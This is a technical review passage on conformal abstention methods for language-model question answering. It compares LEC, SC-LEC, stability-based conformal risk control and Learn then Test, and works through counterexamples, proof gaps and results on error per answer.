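Every error per question is within its limit. Most are further below it than the theory predicts for calibration sets of this size, probably because the test questions happened to be somewhat easier.

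The error rate per answer is less reassuring. Without abstention, Gemini Pro got about 12% of the puzzles wrong. With log-probability as the score and a 5% limit, it declined 61% of them and still got 9.8% of its answers wrong, so it met the limit mostly by answering less. The match counts did much better on these long answers, but Gemini Pro was also the judge, which may have favoured scores based on its own similarity ratings.

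On TriviaQA with the expected match count, tightening the limit from 20% to 10% raised the error per answer from 16.0% to 20.5%, about the same as with no abstention. The 20.5% comes from only about 70 answers, so the rise could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the extra abstention made the answers more reliable.

With the plain match count, the model declined every trivia question under the 10% limit. The appendix tables suggest that this happened because, on about 12% of all questions, all ten extra responses agreed with an answer labelled wrong. Even the strictest threshold would accept these answers. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that agreement scores have this weakness because a model can repeat a widely memorised misconception consistently and with confidence.

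Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also report a negligible difference between conformal risk control and the high-confidence methods. With 3,200 examples and a 10% limit, the difference should be small, because the exact binomial bound allows about 290 errors and conformal risk control allows 319. But some of the high-confidence results cannot be right. With 10 calibration examples and no errors, the exact upper bound on the error rate at δ = 5% is 26%, so no valid method could certify a 10% limit. Yet the version with the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, using the expected match count, answered about 80% of the puzzles with 10 calibration examples. On TriviaQA with 100 calibration examples, the same version averaged 13.1% errors per question under a 10% limit. These results are poor evidence about how much more a model must abstain to get a high-confidence guarantee.

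### Later conformal abstention methods

Later work has moved towards the error per answer. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, argue that users can see whether a model has answered, so they need to know how often its answers are correct. In their method the user sets the answer rate instead of an error limit. The threshold is a quantile of the calibration scores, and the answer rate is within 1/(n + 1) of the chosen value by the rank argument behind conformal prediction.

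They then estimate the accuracy of the answers with Bayes' rule:

P(correct | answered) = P(answered | correct) × P(correct) / P(answered).

Suppose the model gets 600 of 999 calibration questions right, the user sets the answer rate to 50%, and 400 of the 500 accepted answers are correct. The formula gives a lower bound of 79.8%, barely under the observed 80%. Xu and colleagues present this as a finite-sample guarantee, but their proof treats the observed accuracy on the calibration set as the true accuracy. If the model happens to do unusually well on the calibration set, the bound rises too, and in this example it would exceed the true accuracy almost half the time. The exact binomial bound is a sound alternative. It needs no correction for a threshold search, because the threshold depends only on the scores and not on the labels. With δ = 5%, it guarantees an accuracy of about 77%.

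The more useful contribution is the score, which tracks how the model's internal representation of the text changes from layer to layer, especially in the blocks where researchers believe language models store facts. It measures how much these blocks contribute, how far they rotate the representation, and whether the result resembles those of earlier correct answers. A small trained model combines these signals with the token probabilities.

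On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, this score ranked a correct answer from Gemma-3-4B above a wrong one 86% of the time. Semantic entropy, which relies on agreement between samples, did so 44% of the time, which is worse than chance. The score's advantage was much smaller on CommonsenseQA, at 72% against 70%. Averaged over six datasets, 75% of the answers given were correct. The score also needs many labels. Xu and colleagues used 80% of their data to build it and only 10% for calibration.

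*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) returns to a high-confidence limit on the error per answer. Its method amounts to Learn then Test with Bonferroni's correction. The proof is sound for independent draws, though not for all exchangeable data, as the paper states. But the printed algorithm takes its thresholds from the calibration scores and uses the full δ for each, so implementing that version loses the guarantee.

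## Limits on the average error per answer

Conformal risk control limits only the average error per question. Since late 2025, several researchers have tried to get a similar limit on the error per answer. They all begin by turning that ratio into a sum.

We can assign each question a loss of 1 − α if the model answers wrongly, −α if it answers correctly and 0 if it declines. The error per answer is at most α exactly when the expected loss is at most zero. With α = 20%, a wrong answer adds 0.8 to the total loss and a correct one subtracts 0.2, so four correct answers offset one wrong answer.

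The expectation runs over calibration sets as well as questions, so calibration sets that lead to more answers count for more, and those that lead to complete abstention don't count. Suppose half of all calibration sets lead to a model that answers 90% of questions and gets 10% of those answers wrong, and the other half lead to one that answers 10% and gets 60% wrong. The average error per answer is (9 + 6)/(90 + 10) = 15%, although half of all users get a model that gives mostly wrong answers.

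The net cost is not monotone. As the threshold loosens, the total over the calibration set rises by 1 − α for each wrong answer added and falls by α for each correct one. The proof of conformal risk control requires that a stricter threshold never raise the loss on the new question. But a stricter threshold can make the model decline a question it would have answered correctly, which raises the net cost from −α to 0.

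### LEC and its threshold rule

Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2026), in *LEC*, proposed a simple rule based on this sum. LEC stands for linear expectation constraints; the method first appeared in December 2025 and then at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. It picks the loosest threshold at which the calibration total is at most −1. If the model answers k calibration questions and gets W of them wrong, the condition is

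(W + 1) / k ≤ α.

This is nearly the same rule as conformal risk control, but it uses the number of answers instead of the number of questions. With α = 5%, 20 accepted answers without an error are enough, compared with 59 for the exact binomial bound at δ = 5%.

The paper's main theorem guarantees an average error per answer of at most α for any exchangeable data. Error rates in the experiments were close to the chosen limit. For example, with a 5% limit on CommonsenseQA, OpenChat-3.5 got 4.97% of its answers wrong, averaged over 500 random splits. With the same limit on TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-14B kept 71.9% of its correct answers, compared with 62.4% using the Clopper–Pearson bound.

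However, the proof has a gap, because it assumes that the new question has the same expected loss as a calibration question at the chosen threshold. LEC chooses that threshold because the calibration questions did well there, without using the new question. The proof of conformal risk control avoids this problem by requiring a monotone loss, but LEC's loss is not monotone.

### Two counterexamples

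*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) showed that the theorem is false. Zhiyuan Wang is the first author of both papers. The counterexample divides questions into four bands by the model's confidence. From most to least confident, the model gets the first 10% right, the next 10% wrong, the next 40% right and the last 40% wrong.

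| Share of questions answered | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | Error per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 10% | 50% |
| 50% | 10% | 20% |
| 60% | 10% | 16.7% |
| 62.5% | 12.5% | 20% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |

The model meets a 20% target if it answers up to 12.5% of questions, or between 50% and 62.5%. Suppose that, of the 25 calibration examples, 3 fall in the first band, none in the second, 10 in the third and 12 in the fourth. After the 13 correct answers the total is −2.6, so LEC can accept two wrong answers from the last band before the total rises above −1. On the calibration set, 2 of 15 answers are then wrong, or 13%. But at the threshold's average position, the model answers 66% of all questions and gets about 24% of those answers wrong.

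About 7% of calibration sets contain nothing from the second band. LEC answers the most questions with lucky sets like these and often abstains with the others. Wang, Ye and colleagues summed over all 3,276 ways in which 25 examples can fall into four bands and found that LEC abstains completely for 54% of calibration sets, answers 26.0% of questions on average, and has an average error per answer of 20.8%.

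An excess of 0.8 points is small, and finding this example took a search over 33 combinations of distribution and sample size. But a simpler example exceeds the target by much more. Suppose the confidence score is uninformative and the model is wrong on 40% of questions. In 7.8% of calibration sets, the five most confident answers are all correct, which is enough for LEC to answer some questions. No threshold on such a score lowers the error rate, so the average error per answer is 40%, twice the target.

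The same argument applies to any rule that sets a threshold from calibration labels. If some calibration set would lead the rule to answer, a model with a useless score can produce such a set by luck. So only a rule that never answers can keep this average within α for every distribution. A high-confidence guarantee is still possible because it allows such accidents with probability δ. The four-band example also shows that LEC can fail even when a safe threshold exists.

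### Stability

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) replaces monotonicity with stability, meaning that removing one example should barely change the result. It adds α to the net loss, so that the loss is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a correct answer and α for a declined question. The target is then an expected loss of at most α.

Suppose we could pool the new question with the n calibration questions and choose the loosest threshold with an average loss of at most α. We then leave out each question in turn, choose the threshold again from the rest, and compute the loss on the question left out. The penalty β is the average amount by which this loss exceeds the loss at the pooled threshold. Because the questions are exchangeable, the new question is like any other question left out, so its expected loss is at most α + β. For a monotone loss and the usual rule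 of conformal risk control, β is zero.

For an abstaining model, Angelopoulos shows that

β ≤ 2 max(α, 1 − α) E[K] / (n + 1),

where K is the largest number of places in the ranking by which the threshold moves when one example is removed. With α = 10%, n = 999 and an average K of 5, the penalty is at most 0.009.

K can be large when two separate ranges of thresholds meet the error target. Suppose a pool, ranked from most to least confident, contains 20 correct answers, then 40 wrong, then 140 correct, and then only wrong ones. With a 20% target, the loosest threshold accepts 200 answers, 40 of them wrong. Removing one of the 140 correct answers raises the error rate there to 40/199, just over the target. The loosest threshold that meets the target then accepts only the first 25 answers, a move of about 175 places. Angelopoulos also bounds the average K by counting the positions where the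 running error rate is just above α. This bound looks mistaken, because fewer than ten positions qualify in this example.

In practice, Angelopoulos estimates β with the bootstrap, drawing new samples from the calibration set with replacement and measuring the penalty on each. For a ResNet-152 image classifier on ImageNet, with 1,000 calibration images and a 10% target, the estimate was 0.006. Correcting for it raised accuracy on the answered images from just under 90% to slightly above. Learn then Test, with δ = 10%, was much more cautious. But nobody has proved a finite-sample guarantee for the bootstrap estimate, which Angelopoulos leaves to future work. If the estimate of β is too low, the limit on the loss may not hold.

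### The penalty grows as the model answers less

The bound of α + β applies to the loss, not to the error per answer. Let r be the average answer rate. The expected net cost is the expected loss minus α, so it is at most β. Dividing by the answer rate gives

error per answer = α + (expected net cost) / r ≤ α + β/r.

Wang, Ye and colleagues point out that the penalty grows as a model answers fewer questions. With β = 0.006, the penalty is 1 percentage point for a model that answers 60% of questions and 6 points for one that answers 10%. With a 10% target, the limit on the second model's error per answer would be 16%.

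Corollary 3 in Angelopoulos's paper omits this division. It states that the accuracy of the answers is at least 1 − α − β, with β replaced by the bound above. The loss meets the target α exactly when the error per answer does, but if the loss exceeds α by β, the error per answer can exceed α by a different amount.

The useless score shows that the corollary is false, not just that its proof is missing a step. With a 40% error rate and a 20% target, the rule accepts only a few calibration answers, however large the calibration set is. Removing one example therefore moves the threshold by only a few places on average, so the corollary's penalty shrinks towards zero as n grows. For large n, the corollary then implies an accuracy of nearly 80%, but the true accuracy is 60%. The bound with β/r still holds because the answer rate shrinks too.

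LEC's results on real questions fit this pattern. Wang, Ye and colleagues tested it on three datasets with four Qwen models and five targets. The error per answer exceeded the target in 21 of the 60 settings, though usually by so little that it could be chance. The largest excess came at the lowest answer rate. With a 5% target on TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B answered 2.6% of questions and got 7.3% of those answers wrong.

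### SC-LEC: a safe threshold and a short extension

Wang, Ye and colleagues also propose a repair, stability-compensated LEC or SC-LEC. It aims for an expected net cost of zero or less, so there is no excess to divide by the answer rate. The version that answers the most works as follows:

1. Take 20 candidate thresholds from the scores of a separate batch of questions.
2. On a labelled certification set, compute an upper confidence bound on the expected net cost at each candidate, with δ divided by 20.
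3. Keep the candidate whose bound is furthest below zero. This is the safe threshold, and the distance below zero is its margin η. If no bound is below zero, decline everything.
4. Work out how many places h the threshold may move beyond the safe one. Apart from a tiny correction, h is (n + 1)η/(1 − α), rounded down.
5. On a fresh calibration set of n examples, look at the safe threshold and the next h scores, and choose the loosest threshold with a total net cost of at most zero.

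By exchangeability, a new question falls in one of the h extra places with probability at most h/(n + 1). Even if the model got every such question wrong, the extension would add at most (1 − α)h/(n + 1) to the expected loss, which is no more than the margin η. In one run on CommonsenseQA with α = 20%, the margin was 0.0806 and n was 2,738, so h was 275, or about 10% of the calibration set.

This argument limits errors in the extension without using the labels of the final calibration set, so the average limit would still hold if the user accepted all h extra places without looking at those labels. The labels would probably be more useful in the certification set, where they would increase the margin. Another version of SC-LEC relies on the stability argument, but it needs a larger safety reserve and usually answers fewer questions.

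The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the data used to find the safe threshold, the error per answer is at most α on average over final calibration sets and new questions. It doesn't cover the particular threshold the user deploys. The bound also needn't hold if the average includes certification failures. Wang, Ye and colleagues show this in an appendix with the same useless score. Their procedure occasionally certifies it by luck, and 40% of the resulting answers are wrong.

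### Comparison with Learn then Test

The researchers also ran Learn then Test, using exact binomial tests on 20 thresholds with a Bonferroni correction. The table shows the share of questions answered, followed by the error per answer after the slash, over 100 random splits with a 20% target and δ = 5%.

| Method | CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-32B | TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B | TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
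| LEC | 99.96% / 16.0% | 63.8% / 20.2% | 34.7% / 19.9% |
| Safe threshold alone | 67.3% / 5.4% | 37.2% / 9.9% | 0.4% / 12.2% |
| SC-LEC | 77.5% / 7.8% | 39.0% / 10.4% | 0.4% / 12.2% |
| Learn then Test, calibration labels only | 99.9% / 16.0% | 55.9% / 16.1% | 25.6% / 14.1% |
| Learn then Test, all labels | 99.9% / 16.0% | 57.7% / 16.9% | 27.9% / 15.6% |

On CommonsenseQA, the 32-billion-parameter model gets only about 16% of questions wrong with almost no abstention, so it meets the 20% target without declining any. SC-LEC still leaves 22.5% of questions unanswered, mainly because it chooses the safe threshold with the largest margin. The margin is the answer rate times the gap between α and the error per answer, and it tends to be largest at a fairly strict threshold. When Wang, Ye and colleagues used the loosest certified threshold instead, SC-LEC answered 99.97% of questions.

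On TriviaQA, the 7-billion-parameter model is wrong on more than half of the questions. Its best margin was so small that certification succeeded in only 2 of 100 splits, and SC-LEC abstained on nearly every question. Learn then Test answered about a quarter of the questions using the same scores. The stability-based version of SC-LEC answered no TriviaQA questions at this target with any of the four models.

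Learn then Test answered more questions than SC-LEC in 51 of the 60 settings, the same number in three and fewer in six. In the three ties, both methods declined every question. In the six settings where Learn then Test answered fewer, both methods answered more than 99% of questions, and their answer rates differed by less than 0.3 percentage points.

Learn then Test also gives a high-confidence guarantee, which is what most users want. On CommonsenseQA, it needed only the 2,738 calibration labels, while SC-LEC used 6,572 labels in total. An average guarantee usually allows a higher answer rate, but SC-LEC loses this advantage because it leaves enough margin for every answer in the extension to be wrong, when only 23% of them were wrong in the CommonsenseQA test.

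The comparison is somewhat unfair to SC-LEC because it uses the version with the largest margin. With the loosest certified threshold and a 20% target on CommonsenseQA, SC-LEC answered a share of questions within about 2.5 points of Learn then Test's for all four models. But it still had the weaker guarantee, and it answered more questions than Learn then Test for only one model, by less than 0.1 points.

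### Monotonised losses and finite grids

Another approach is to make the loss monotone by replacing each question's loss with its worst value at any stricter threshold. The ordinary proof then applies, but the result is useless for the error per answer. Every correct answer would be declined at some stricter threshold, so correct answers could no longer offset even a single expected error.

Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, therefore monotonise the average loss over the calibration set instead of the loss on each question. A threshold then passes only if every stricter one does too. This keeps the credit for correct answers, but the guarantee holds only in the limit of an infinitely large calibration set. The rule can also make the model abstain more than necessary. In the four-band example, even with unlimited data, it would stop at answering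 12.5% of questions and never reach the safe region around 60%.

Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, keep the original loss but restrict the search to m thresholds fixed in advance. For independent draws and a loss between 0 and 1, they prove that the expected loss exceeds α by at most

√(ln(2m) / 2n) + 1 / (2√(2n ln(2m))).

With 100 thresholds, the excess is 5.6 percentage points for n = 1,000 and 1.8 points for n = 10,000. Doubling the number of thresholds adds little, but a matching lower bound shows that the rule's worst-case excess is at least of order √(ln(m)/n). For the error per answer, the excess is again divided by the answer rate. With 10,000 examples, this gives 3.6 points if the model answers half of all questions and 18 points if it answers a tenth.

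Aldirawi and colleagues can remove the excess by lowering the target by the same amount, if the strictest threshold is known to meet the lower target. Complete abstention does not meet it, because its loss is exactly α in Angelopoulos's version. The user would first have to find a threshold that is safe by a known margin, as in SC-LEC.
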